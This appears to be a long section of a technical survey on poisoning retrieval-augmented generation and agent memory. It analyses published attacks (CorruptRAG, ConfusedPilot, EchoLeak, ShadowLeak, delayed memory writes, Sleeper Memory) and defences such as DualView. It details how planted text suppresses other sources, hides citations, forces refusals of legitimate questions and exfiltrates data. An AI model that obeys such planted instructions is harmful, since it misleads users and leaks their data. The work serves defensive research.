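*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to one passage per question. Under this limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded 52–83% of the time, depending on the question set and which of four OpenAI models answered. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84–98% of the time. Its passage includes the correct answer but labels it outdated and presents the attacker's answer as current, which gives the model a reason to discount the clean passages retrieved with it.

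CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer in advance, which is fairly easy for public facts but harder for a company's internal prices. The tests also used questions with short factual answers, unlike "Why is the pump order late?", which has no single answer to replace.

In the same experiments, an attacker with one passage succeeded 64–95% of the time using a planted instruction, more often than with PoisonedRAG's false passage in all 12 combinations of model and question set. When the attacker had five passages, Zou and colleagues found that false information worked better than instructions. A false passage has to be more convincing than the clean ones, which is easy when there are hardly any, whereas an instruction can tell the model to ignore the clean ones. But instructions are easier to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a language model used as a detector caught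 95% of the instruction passages but only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages.

### What ToxicRAG counts as a hit

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used one document per question, but with a longer story. The document describes what people used to believe and invented events that changed it, then attributes the new answer to a list of supposed authorities. The attack succeeded in 61–91% of cases across three question sets and four small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For every combination of question set and model, it matched the best rival attack or beat it by up to 11 percentage points.

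These results come from very small corpora. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115–127 clean passages, chosen for their relevance to the 100 test questions. They added 100 planted documents, one per question, so nearly half of the index was planted. The HotpotQA index had 200 clean passages and 100 planted ones.

Lu and colleagues counted a retrieval as a hit if *any* planted document reached the top five, including one written for a different question. The hit rate on Natural Questions was 100%, but five passages drawn at random from that index would include a planted one about 95% of the time. On average, 47% of the retrieved passages were planted, which is roughly the planted share of the index. The hit rate is therefore very weak evidence that ToxicRAG's documents rank well for the questions they target, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure.

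MS MARCO is more informative, because its index had 9,139 clean passages and planted documents made up only about 1% of it. The hit rate there was 66%, and the attack succeeded in 61–63% of cases. If success required a planted document in the prompt, the attack worked at least 92% of the time when one was retrieved. Most failures therefore came from retrieval, and a trigger fragment might have prevented some of them.

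Lu and colleagues reran the older attacks with one document each and got much lower success rates than Zhang and colleagues did. PoisonedRAG succeeded 22–46% of the time, and the stronger version of CorruptRAG 55–77%. The reason for the gap isn't clear, because the two studies used different models and corpora. Lu and colleagues also ran each test only once and may not have used the same questions for every attack, so differences of a few percentage points between attacks mean little.

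### When clean passages outnumber planted ones

Zhang and colleagues say that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. "Only" is too strong, because in their own results a single planted passage still succeeded at least 52% of the time. One planted passage in five may also be outnumbered by less than four to one. They checked 50 queries from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five, and the other passages supported neither the correct answer nor the planted one.

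The number of planted passages does matter, though. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) re-tested PoisonedRAG on Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, planting either one passage or five for each of 100 questions per dataset. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. With one planted passage instead of five, endorsements fell from 77 to 35 on HotpotQA and from 59 to 42 on Natural Questions.

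If each passage had an independent 35% chance of success, five would succeed 88% of the time, but the observed rate was 77%. On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives 93%, but the observed rate was 59%. The additional passages therefore helped much less than they would have if their chances were independent, even though they also pushed clean passages out of the prompt. Dahal and Xiong tested planted passages one at a time and found that most successes came from a single passage.

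These numbers depend a good deal on the scoring method. Earlier studies commonly counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. By that rule, one planted passage succeeded on 60 HotpotQA questions instead of 35, because the rule also counts responses that mention the false answer only to reject it. Zou and colleagues checked PoisonedRAG's answers by hand, and their counts differed from that rule's results by no more than eight points. Dahal and Xiong found a much larger gap, so the older rates for single passages may also be too high.

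Adding correct material to a corpus also weakens these attacks. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) expanded standard corpora with texts containing the right answers, and the attacks' success rates fell consistently as the corpora grew. In the original Natural Questions corpus, most queries retrieve only one correct text. When Zhang and colleagues added correct passages, PoisonedRAG's success rate with a single planted passage fell from 69% to 14%, while the success rates of the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 95–97% to about 80%.

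Both of the attacker's conditions are therefore harder to meet when the store has many good documents on a subject. The planted text must compete with more documents for a place in the top five, and if it gets one, the model is less likely to base its answer on it. A company's store probably has the most documents on common questions and the fewest on unusual ones, where employees are least able to notice a wrong answer.

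### One question, a trigger word or any question

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and the trigger fragments all target a question chosen in advance, but the payload can still work when the question is worded differently. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, PoisonedRAG's success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Chang, Bao and colleagues saw retrieval fall by less than 10% on most corpora after rephrasing, and they recovered the loss by optimising one fragment for several phrasings.

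A document planted to change the answer to one question is less likely to change the answers to other questions on the same subject. Suppose an attacker has planted the claim that we live in the 19th century. According to Zhang and colleagues, the simpler version of CorruptRAG can change the answer to "What century do we live in?" but not to "Are we living in the 19th century?" They designed a second version, which rewrites the claim as a coherent passage, to influence related questions.

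Other attacks target only queries that contain a chosen trigger word, such as a product name. Zhang and colleagues describe one called Phantom, which plants text that steers the answers to those queries towards something biased or harmful. Such an attack would affect every question about the clerk's pump but not the company's other searches, so someone testing the assistant would be less likely to find it.

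The broadest approach is to plant text that ranks highly for almost any question. The random characters in the earlier table come from an attack of this type, which Zou and colleagues call corpus poisoning and which requires access to the retriever's weights. In their tests, the planted text filled 97–100% of the retrieved places, but the attack succeeded only 1–3% of the time because the text contained no claim for the model to repeat.

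The choice of target determines how many tasks count towards the payload's exposure. Suppose employees make 1,000 requests a month and five of them ask the clerk's target question. A narrow payload that the system retrieves every time for that question gets five readings. A broad one that it retrieves for 3% of all requests gets 30. (These numbers are illustrative.)

### An email competition with a retrieval step

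Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran the public competition whose samples appear in the survey of benchmarks above. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get an email assistant to send an unauthorised message. Two of the four scenarios guaranteed that the assistant would read the attacker's email:

| Level | What the user asks for | How the attacker's email gets in |
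|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two latest emails | Always included, in second place |
| 2 | A summary of the ten latest emails | Always included, near the middle |
| 3 | An answer about a named project | Only if it ranks among the ten most relevant |
| 4 | An answer about a quarterly budget | Only if it ranks among the ten most relevant |

At levels 3 and 4, an attempt could fail before the email reached the model. Some teams used the subject line to make the email more relevant to the expected question and put the instruction in the body, much like PoisonedRAG's two-part text. Others hid the instruction in the subject line and made the body look like ordinary mail.

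Levels 2 and 3 give the closest comparison for measuring how much harder retrieval makes the attack, since both put ten emails in the prompt and have the same goal. But they also differ in the user's request and the order of the emails. Level 4 also has a harder goal, because the attacker must get the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and send it. The organisers told participants how retrieval worked and which topic the user would ask about, and gave feedback on each stage of every attempt. An outsider emailing a real company would usually have neither this information nor the feedback.

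Abdelnabi and colleagues found that, among attempts on GPT-4o-mini where the email reached the prompt, longer contexts led to more successful attacks. Retrieving ten emails instead of two makes the planted email more likely to reach the prompt, and the longer context may also make the attack more likely to succeed once it does.

About 29,000 of the 208,095 unique prompts made the assistant send the message, and about 3,000 did so without the competition's defences detecting them. After the competition, the organisers replayed attacks on other models. These attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 47% against GPT-5 mini. The organisers also had a model write 500 new attacks based on techniques that had worked in the second phase. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The second phase used only levels 1 and 2, so the techniques came from scenarios where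 the attacker did not have to worry about retrieval.

### Agents that search more than once

The simplest RAG system runs one search per question. An agent can run several, and *SoK* describes how it bases each new query on what it has already retrieved. If an employee asks why the pump order is late, the agent might search for the order number, the supplier, the part and the shipping terms, and the clerk's ticket needs to rank highly in only one of those searches. If each search had an independent 20% chance of returning the ticket, five searches would return it at least once 67% of the time. Five rewordings of the same query would add much less, because they would mostly return the same passages.

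A payload written for one exact question may lose more from the agent's rewording than it gains from the extra searches. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on an agent that alternated between reasoning and searching. The attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO, compared with 91–99% in the one-search system. The planted passages began with the user's full question, so they may have matched the agent's own, often shorter, queries less well. The agent could also keep searching and find more clean passages. The test doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the drop.

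Chang, Bao and colleagues found that their email agents often reworded the user's question before searching, sometimes heavily. In an attack meant to spread through email, a payload containing a copy of the user's question reached the top five search results in only 56% of GPT-4o's trials. When a ten-token trigger fragment replaced the question, it reached the top five in every trial.

Once the agent has read a planted passage, the attacker can also influence the searches that follow. For example, the clerk's first ticket could mention an invented fault code that only the clerk's second ticket explains. An agent that looked up the code would almost certainly retrieve the second ticket. The attacker would no longer have to guess what the employee will ask, because the first ticket supplies the search term.

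## How shared documents spread a payload across users and time

If the clerk's ticket ranks in the top *k* for a common question, it reaches everyone who asks that question, including people the clerk doesn't know. Some of them can open files that the employee with the late pump order can't. Copies of the ticket's contents may also remain after the ticket is gone.

### The writer's permissions and the reader's

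An office assistant usually works with the permissions of whoever is asking. It can open the files that person can open and, if it has the tools, send mail from their account. If it follows an instruction in the clerk's ticket, it uses those permissions, although the clerk only had permission to open a ticket. Security researchers call such a program a *confused deputy*, because someone with less authority tricks it into using its own. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers from a company's own files and mail.

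The same ticket can therefore do very different amounts of harm depending on whose assistant reads it. Suppose it contains an instruction to send out any information the assistant can find about other suppliers. A warehouse worker's assistant might find some stock levels, while the purchasing director's could find contracts and rival bids.

Permission checks on retrieval don't solve this problem, because everyone has permission to read the ticket. The checks are still useful for stopping the warehouse worker from reading rival bids through the assistant.

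An example with illustrative numbers shows what the clerk gains from a shared store. Suppose 200 employees each ask the relevant question once, five of them can open the contracts, and the attack has an independent 2% chance of working each time an assistant reads the ticket. The chance of at least one success among the five is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

If the clerk instead emailed one employee at random, and that employee's assistant read the email, the chance of succeeding against one of the five would be 5/200 × 2%, or 0.05%. Emailing all five would also give a 9.6% chance, but the clerk would have to know who they were.

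### A false report in a shared folder

The attacker in *ConfusedPilot* is an employee who can put a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's shared document store, and let colleagues read it. In the paper's example, Alice, a sales manager, writes a report showing that fleece-jacket revenue is up in three regions and recommending that the company expand. Eve, who works under her, uploads a second report with lower figures and a recommendation to close the business down. Bob, the sales director, then asks Copilot about jacket sales.

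The attack failed when it relied on false figures alone. Copilot described both reports and linked to each, so Bob would have seen the conflict. False passages worked much better in the tests by Zou and colleagues, but those tests used questions with short factual answers. Bob's question was open-ended, so Copilot could present both reports.

Eve then added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others, and Copilot stopped mentioning Alice's. RoyChowdhury and colleagues say the sentence worked at the start, in the middle or at the end of the file. Two further additions had different effects:

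- An instruction not to cite the file, supposedly for privacy reasons, removed the link to Eve's report, so Bob could no longer check who wrote it.
- A notice marking the contents as confidential made Copilot refuse to answer the question at all, even though Alice's genuine report was still in the store.

The refusal is an unusual harm because a security feature caused it. An employee with no authority over sales data could stop Copilot from answering any of their senior colleagues' questions about it, and those colleagues would have to search for the files by hand.

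The paper is better evidence that these attacks are possible than of how often they work. It reports how long the attacks took to affect Copilot's answers but gives no success rates. Its sample answers also combine Alice's revenue figures with the percentage falls from Eve's report, so they may be illustrations rather than exact transcripts. The tests date from 2024, so Copilot may now respond differently.

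### From upload to deletion

Suppose the clerk emails a delivery schedule to a buyer at the manufacturer, who saves it in a folder the whole company can search. A payload in the file does nothing until the assistant's software indexes the file.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured this delay by asking Copilot the same question repeatedly until its answer changed. With one planted file among 100 genuine ones on the subject, the instruction to ignore other documents took effect after 74 seconds. With five planted files among 500 genuine ones, it took 336 seconds, and with 50 among 500 it took 406. The confidentiality notice and the instruction not to cite the file took longer to work when used alone, but the longest delay was 712 seconds, about 12 minutes. If a company scans new files for injected instructions only once a night, its assistant could be using the clerk's file for hours before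 the scan.

With five planted files, the delay rose from 336 to 587 seconds when Eve could read only half of the 500 genuine files. It isn't obvious why Eve's read access to the genuine files should matter, since Bob was the one asking. The paper doesn't give a reason, but differences in how busy the indexing service was might explain part of the gap.

In a system without stored data, an injection has to work during the request that brings it in, because the next request starts clean. Once the software has indexed the file, though, the payload can remain in the store until a matching question retrieves it. The person asking might have joined the company after the clerk's file arrived. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes the same change for agents that keep a memory between sessions.

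The text may also spread to other files. Bob might paste Copilot's answer into a planning memo, which Copilot could then retrieve when someone else asks about jackets. If the memo contains only the false figures, it's misinformation under Bob's name, but if it also contains the instruction, it's a second payload. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this as a cascade. An agent that saves its own output can cause one without a user copying anything.

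If the file is already influencing answers, an attacker who edits it after a review, as in a rug pull, may see the change take effect in less than two minutes. When Eve's file was already suppressing other documents, an added instruction not to cite the file took effect after 38–107 seconds, compared with 213–687 seconds when that instruction was used alone.

Deletion doesn't take effect immediately either. Copilot searched an index of the documents that the service updated at intervals, so it could answer from text the owner had already deleted.

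| What the owner removed | How long Copilot's answers still used it | How long new documents that Copilot wrote still used it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text, by editing the file | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Planted file, by deleting it | 42 seconds | Not at all |
| Genuine text, by editing the file | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Genuine file, by deleting it | 164 seconds | Not at all |

A different attack targets the genuine files. If a manager shares a confidential file by mistake and deletes it a minute later, a colleague who was not meant to see it may still be able to get its contents from Copilot.

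RoyChowdhury and colleagues present the delay before a deleted file stops affecting Copilot's answers as a way to spread false information without a trace, because the answer then links to a planted file that no longer exists. The threat seems small unless the attacker knows when the victim will ask. Suppose employees ask five relevant questions a month, spread evenly over 160 working hours. The chance that one of them falls within the 42 seconds after deletion is about 1 in 2,700. A malicious employee who deletes the file while the victim is typing the question would have a much better chance, as would an attacker whose target uses a system that updates its index once a week. The 2024 measurements cover only Copilot with up to 500 relevant documents.

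Bob's memo is likely to be the more lasting problem, because deleting Eve's report leaves the memo in place. The company may also have copies in email attachments, earlier versions of the file and backups, and restoring one of these could put the text back into the index. To remove the payload, an operator has to find these copies as well.

### Demonstrations in commercial products

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot found by the security company Aim Security, shows how much an attacker's permissions can differ from the assistant's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack. The attacker emailed someone whose Copilot had access to their organisation's content. Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions, which led it to retrieve data from elsewhere in the organisation. It then encoded that data in an outgoing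 request that the attacker could observe.

The public register of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to both records, an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user. The possible damage depended on what Copilot could read for the recipient. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

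The subtitle of *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls the exploit the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" here means that the researchers attacked a commercial product, not that criminals used the flaw against anyone.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot attack, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, using invisible characters. The data left only if the user clicked the link. A researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. Removing links blocks one way to steal data, but the planted text can still enter the prompt and change the answer.

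ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack, used an email with visually hidden instructions to target users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. The instructions were to find sensitive data in the inbox, put it in a web address, and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after receiving the report.

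Security Boulevard's more recent *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* (2026) describes tests on OpenClaw, an agent also in *LivePI*, using content that people share in chats. The victim couldn't see the planted instruction, but OpenClaw treated it as coming from its authenticated user and ran the attacker's code. The researchers warn that, because OpenClaw keeps a memory by default, a single piece of widely shared content could compromise many users' systems unless the agent runs in a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach). They disclosed the flaws to OpenClaw's developers but didn't claim that anyone had spread such content.

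| Case | Who could write | What the attack put at risk | How long the text could stay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot link attack, 2024 | Anyone who could email the user | The user's inbox | Until the user deletes the email | Fixed July 2024 |
| ConfusedPilot, 2024 | An employee who could share a file | Answers to colleagues, and recently deleted files | As long as the file stays shared, plus 42 seconds | The paper proposes defences but reports no fix |
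| EchoLeak, 2025 | Anyone who could email the user | Company content that Copilot could retrieve | Until the user deletes the email | Fixed, with no known exploitation |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Anyone who could email the user | The connected Gmail inbox | Until the user deletes the email | Fixed August 2025 |
| OpenClaw message objects, 2026 | Anyone whose content reached the user's chats | The system OpenClaw ran on | Possibly longer than the message, through memory | Disclosed to the developers |

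The times for emails are inferences from how mailboxes work, since the disclosures didn't measure them. Automatic deletion would shorten these times, and an archive the assistant can search would extend them.

All five cases are demonstrations by researchers, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen. None of the accounts identifies a victim, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has been attacked, because an operator may not notice an attack that leaves no trace on its own machines.

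Only ConfusedPilot used a store that many employees share, and it shows that a shared file can influence what colleagues learn from their assistant. The email attacks show that an outsider's text can reach data the outsider has no right to see. An attacker who combined the two, with a shared file that made each reader's assistant send out data, could reach many people's data with one file. This would work only if the assistant had a way to send data out.

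### How outside text becomes a trusted source

The clerk's delivery schedule came from outside the company, but the document store may list the buyer who saved it as its owner. If the assistant's policy treats employee-owned files as trusted, it will treat the clerk's text as trusted too. Chang and colleagues caution that a trusted label doesn't make content harmless or authorise every instruction in it. Retrieval can add to the problem because, according to Ahmed and colleagues, models often implicitly treat retrieved text as trusted when it arrives through a channel the operator controls.

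An agent can also turn outside text into trusted text by itself. *DualView* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls this *stored* indirect prompt injection. The paper starts from the Dual LLM pattern, a defence in which one model chooses the tool calls and a separate, quarantined model handles untrusted text. The first model sees a symbol in place of each piece of untrusted text. It can pass the symbol to a tool but can't read the text behind it, so a payload can't instruct it.

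Earlier versions of this defence track untrusted text only inside the agent's context. Suppose the manufacturer's assistant reads the shipping page and saves some notes for the employee:

1. The page's text enters the agent's context as a symbol.
2. The agent writes the notes to a file. People and other programs need to read the file, so it has to contain the original text.
3. A week later, the agent opens the file to answer another question. The text now comes from a local file, and the agent reads it as trusted data.

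DualView gives the file two views. People and ordinary programs see the original text, while the agent still sees the symbol, even after writing the text out and reading it back. DualView sends each tool call to the appropriate view and keeps the two synchronised. Kim and colleagues apply the same method to the shell (the program that runs typed commands), network connections and other agents. They built DualView as a plug-in for OpenClaw that intercepts tool calls, so the agent's tools don't have to change.

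Kim and colleagues tested DualView on a benchmark of indirect injections and on a second benchmark, PinchBench. They report that it blocked every attack, including the stored ones, while the agent remained nearly as useful as it was without protection. These results don't rule out failures on other attacks. A better reason to expect the defence to withstand new wording is that the model choosing the tool calls never reads the untrusted text.

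That argument depends on the software correctly identifying untrusted text. It can track the shipping page because the agent fetched it, but the clerk's schedule is harder to track because a person saved it by hand. If DualView treated the schedule as the buyer's own file, the agent would read the payload in full. If it treated every file in a shared folder as untrusted, the payload would stay hidden, but the agent might have more trouble with ordinary tasks that rely on instructions in company documents. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks for a summary that follows the company's tutorial on writing summaries.

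People who share a document store may not all use the same protection. If one employee's assistant runs DualView and saves notes to a company folder, the saved file contains the original text so that people and other software can read it. A colleague's unprotected assistant would presumably read that text too, including any payload. DualView also wouldn't stop Bob from opening Eve's report and believing the figures, because people see the original text.

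### Payloads on the public web

A web page is the most widely shared kind of document, since anyone's agent can read it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes instructions that the security company Forcepoint found planted on live websites. Some were fairly mild. One falsely claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. Another told the model to credit a named person with the content and recommend him for consulting work.

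Other payloads could do serious damage. One was written to make a coding agent delete files and directories, and another to obtain a secret API key, a credential that lets software use a paid or private service. A third contained a payment link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and instructions for completing the transaction. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani thinks this detail shows the payload was meant for immediate use, not as a test. His reading of the attacker's intention is reasonable, but the report doesn't identify anyone who lost money or any agent that followed the instructions.

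The danger also depends on the permissions of the agent that reads the payload, as it does in a company's document store. Sewani considers a browser assistant that can only summarise pages low-risk, but an agent that can send email, run commands or make payments a high-impact target. A payload that tells an agent to pay $5,000 is harmless if the agent has no payment tool.

Google's security team searched for such pages on a larger scale in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and published the result in late April 2026. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the blogger h-ludens, the number of pages in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

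A growth rate doesn't show how common these pages are, let alone how long they last. Suppose the scan had found 1,000 malicious pages in November and 1,320 in February. If all the original pages were still there, attackers would have added 320 in three months. If all the original pages had disappeared, they would have added at least 1,320. The growth rate is 32% either way, even though the payloads last much longer in the first case. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by checking the same addresses in successive crawls, although they would miss text that an attacker posted and removed between crawls.

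Searches like these probably also find some kinds of attack more easily than others. Forcepoint says common signs of an injection include phrases that tell a model to ignore its previous instructions or that address it as a language model. Such phrases are easy to search for, but they resemble the blunt interruptions that largely failed against GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' experiments. A false delivery date on a supplier's page, or a payload worded as part of an ordinary procedure, contains nothing distinctive to search for. A public archive also leaves out private mailboxes, company folders and most pages that require a login, where the demonstrations against Copilot took place.

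Neither survey measured how often agents read the pages. Website owners could estimate this from their server logs, at least for agents that identify themselves, and researchers could publish their own pages and count the visits. To estimate how often agents obey what they read, researchers could add a harmless instruction to their pages, such as a request to open a second page. The share of visiting agents that followed it would be an estimate of *s* for that instruction, though an instruction to send money would probably succeed less often.

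## When a payload is copied into the agent's memory or output

When a clerk emails one employee, the employee's assistant normally reads the email once. But many assistants have a *memory*, a set of notes, preferences and rules that they save and reload in later sessions. If the assistant saves text from the clerk's email to memory, or copies it into a document that the company later indexes, it can read that text again without opening the email. This is *write-back*, and it can turn single-point access into persistent access without the attacker doing anything more.

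### From one reading to a lasting entry

The saved text doesn't have to look like a command. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

The attack has to get through four stages:

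1. Write: the agent reads the email and saves the false address.
2. Storage: the entry stays in memory, despite any merging or tidying by the system.
3. Recall: a later request brings the entry into the prompt.
4. Effect: the model acts on it.

In some assistants, the model decides what to save and calls a memory tool. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and extracts what seems useful, often rewriting it. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that earlier attacks were designed on the assumption that the agent would store the injected text directly. Its attack disguises a trigger phrase as a name, because names tend to survive rewriting unchanged.

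Torres and colleagues tested five agents with four models. On average, about 98% of the payloads got into memory and about 60% were effective later. They note that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, which makes the first figure less surprising. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

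A variation on the earlier exposure formula shows why deleting the email may not help. Let *w* be the chance that the agent saves the payload the one time it reads the email, and let *r* and *s* now describe the saved entry. The chance of at least one success over *T* later tasks is

*w*[1 − (1 − *rs*)ᵀ].

Suppose, for illustration, that *w* is 0.3, with *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.04 as before. Over 200 tasks, the attacker has a 29% chance of success. That doesn't change if the user deletes the email after the agent has read it, but deleting the memory entry after 20 tasks would cut the chance to 10%. However long the entry lasts, the chance can't rise above *w*, because the agent reads the email only once and so has only one opportunity to save the payload. This limit doesn't apply to a support ticket in a shared store, because each new reading gives the agent another opportunity to save the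 payload.

PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* describes a since-patched flaw in Microsoft Copilot Personal that let attackers use web content to plant instructions in the assistant's memory. Revoking the user's sessions did not necessarily remove those instructions.

An agent can also make new copies of an old entry. If it saves a record of each session, including the memories it recalled, every use of a poisoned entry may produce another. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, leaves recalled text out of the record for this reason. But the record still includes the agent's own messages, which might repeat what it recalled. An operator who finds one poisoned entry therefore needs to look for others derived from it.

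### The Einstein document in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an apparently ordinary document about Albert Einstein. The user asked for a summary. A hidden condition in the attack delayed the memory write until the user's next message:

1. Copilot wrote the summary and, following the planted instruction, asked whether the information had been helpful.
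2. The user replied. A positive or a negative answer would do.
3. The reply met the attacker's condition, and Copilot saved a malicious instruction to memory.
4. In later conversations, the saved instruction influenced responses that contained the user's secrets.

The user received the summary they had asked for, and a request for feedback is too common to arouse much suspicion. The memory write also happened after Copilot had read the document, so a check that looked for suspicious tool calls only while Copilot was processing the file would have found none. Microsoft (2026), in a post on protecting AI memory, calls this technique "delayed tool invocation" and attributes its effectiveness to the time between exposure and execution.

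Once Copilot had saved the instruction, the user didn't need to give feedback again or reopen the document. The case shows that the chain can work in a commercial product, but a single demonstration can't show how often users would have answered the question or how often Copilot would have complied.

### Waiting for the user to mention their taxes

A particular subject can also trigger a saved payload. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sends one email to a user whose assistant can read and send mail. The payload enters the assistant's memory and does nothing until the user discusses a sensitive subject, such as their taxes or health. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. An attack counts as successful only if that email contains all the personal details in the user's message.

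Das and colleagues ran the attack on four memory designs. These are the success rates when the sensitive request came after 100 harmless sessions:

| Memory design | How it saves and recalls text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | The model saves notes with a tool, and every note goes into every prompt | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | A separate model extracts facts, and the ten most relevant go into the prompt | 80% | 85% |
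| RAG | The software saves past conversations in chunks and retrieves the eight most relevant | 85% | 80% |
| Sliding window | Past conversations stay in the prompt until it is full, then the oldest text drops out | 100% | 60% |

With no memory, the rates were 5% and 0%. GPT-5-mini may have scored low on the explicit list because the payload was saved only if the model called a tool, whereas Mem0 and RAG save text automatically. Rates for the whole chain can't confirm this, because the attack could also have failed at a later stage.

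The attacker in these tests knew the assistant's system prompt, tools and memory design, but not the model's weights. A search program tried eight new versions of the email per round for up to 40 rounds, or up to 320 in total. It tuned each attack on one case, and the researchers then tested the best version on four others with different wording and personal details, so the attacks weren't merely fitted to one conversation. Each rate in the table comes from 60 runs.

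The attack's success rate did not decline steadily between the first session and the hundredth, but it did depend on the order of the harmless sessions. When Das and colleagues shuffled them 20 times, the attack on the sliding window reached 100% in 14 runs and did much worse in the other six. The 100% in the table therefore overstates the average across possible histories. Enough later conversation would also push the email out of the sliding window, while a note in an explicit list stays until someone or something removes it.

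A payload that acts only when one subject comes up misses most of its chances to act, which lowers *r*, but when it does act, the user has just typed out their income or medical history. An employee who checked the assistant's behaviour the day after the email arrived would probably see nothing wrong.

### What six models saved and later used

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the stages separately. Their Sleeper Memory attack uses a document to make an assistant save a false statement about its user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular site. They paired documents with 700 attacker goals. Of these, 500 were about the assistant's conversation, such as the user's supposed preferences or beliefs, and 200 were about actions such as running code or handling files.

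A write counted as successful only if the saved entry kept the attacker's meaning. The table gives write rates for a model that saves memories itself and for a separate memory manager that monitors the conversation. The last column, which covers only action goals, shows how often the agent followed a recalled entry during a related request.

| Model | Conversation goals: model writes | Conversation goals: manager writes | Action goals: model writes | Action goals: manager writes | Acted on the entry once recalled |
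|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |

The separate manager saved fewer false memories with every model, though it often still saved more than half. In the main tests, another model chose which memories were relevant, and it selected the planted action entries for 94–98% of related requests and 13–18% of unrelated ones. A system that puts every memory into the prompt, as Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does, would recall the entry every time. But even when an action entry was recalled for an unrelated request, the agents followed it only 6–17% of the time.

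The 60–89% in the last column is also the paper's headline range, and it applies only after the entry has reached the prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the rates for the three measured stages gives

6.5% × 94% × 60% ≈ 3.7%.

The paper's end-to-end estimates for related requests range from 3.0% to 66.0% for action goals, depending on the model, and from 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation goals. Sonnet's low rate on action goals is almost entirely due to how rarely it saved them to memory. Once an entry was in memory, Sonnet acted on it more than half the time. If a company switched to Sonnet but kept memories that another model had written, it would presumably lose much of that protection.

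How often the models saved the false memory also depended on how the attacker prepared the payload. An automated search used one model to propose payload templates and a second to criticise the failures, and kept the versions that worked best. A simpler attack hid the false memory in an invented user review. When the models wrote their own memories, this attack worked less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and never on Sonnet, but it succeeded on 62–79% of conversation goals against the other three models.

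The surrounding software also affected the results. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every planted conversation memory in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's, but fewer in set-ups modelled on Anthropic's or Google's. The numbers in the table therefore apply to a model together with its memory tool and the way it receives documents.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chat products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the intended memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. They chose the attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the results are good evidence that the laboratory findings carry over to real products, but not an estimate of how often a new attack would work. This selection also helps explain why Claude's 24 out of 25 differs so much from its scores in the table.

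### MINJA and ordinary queries

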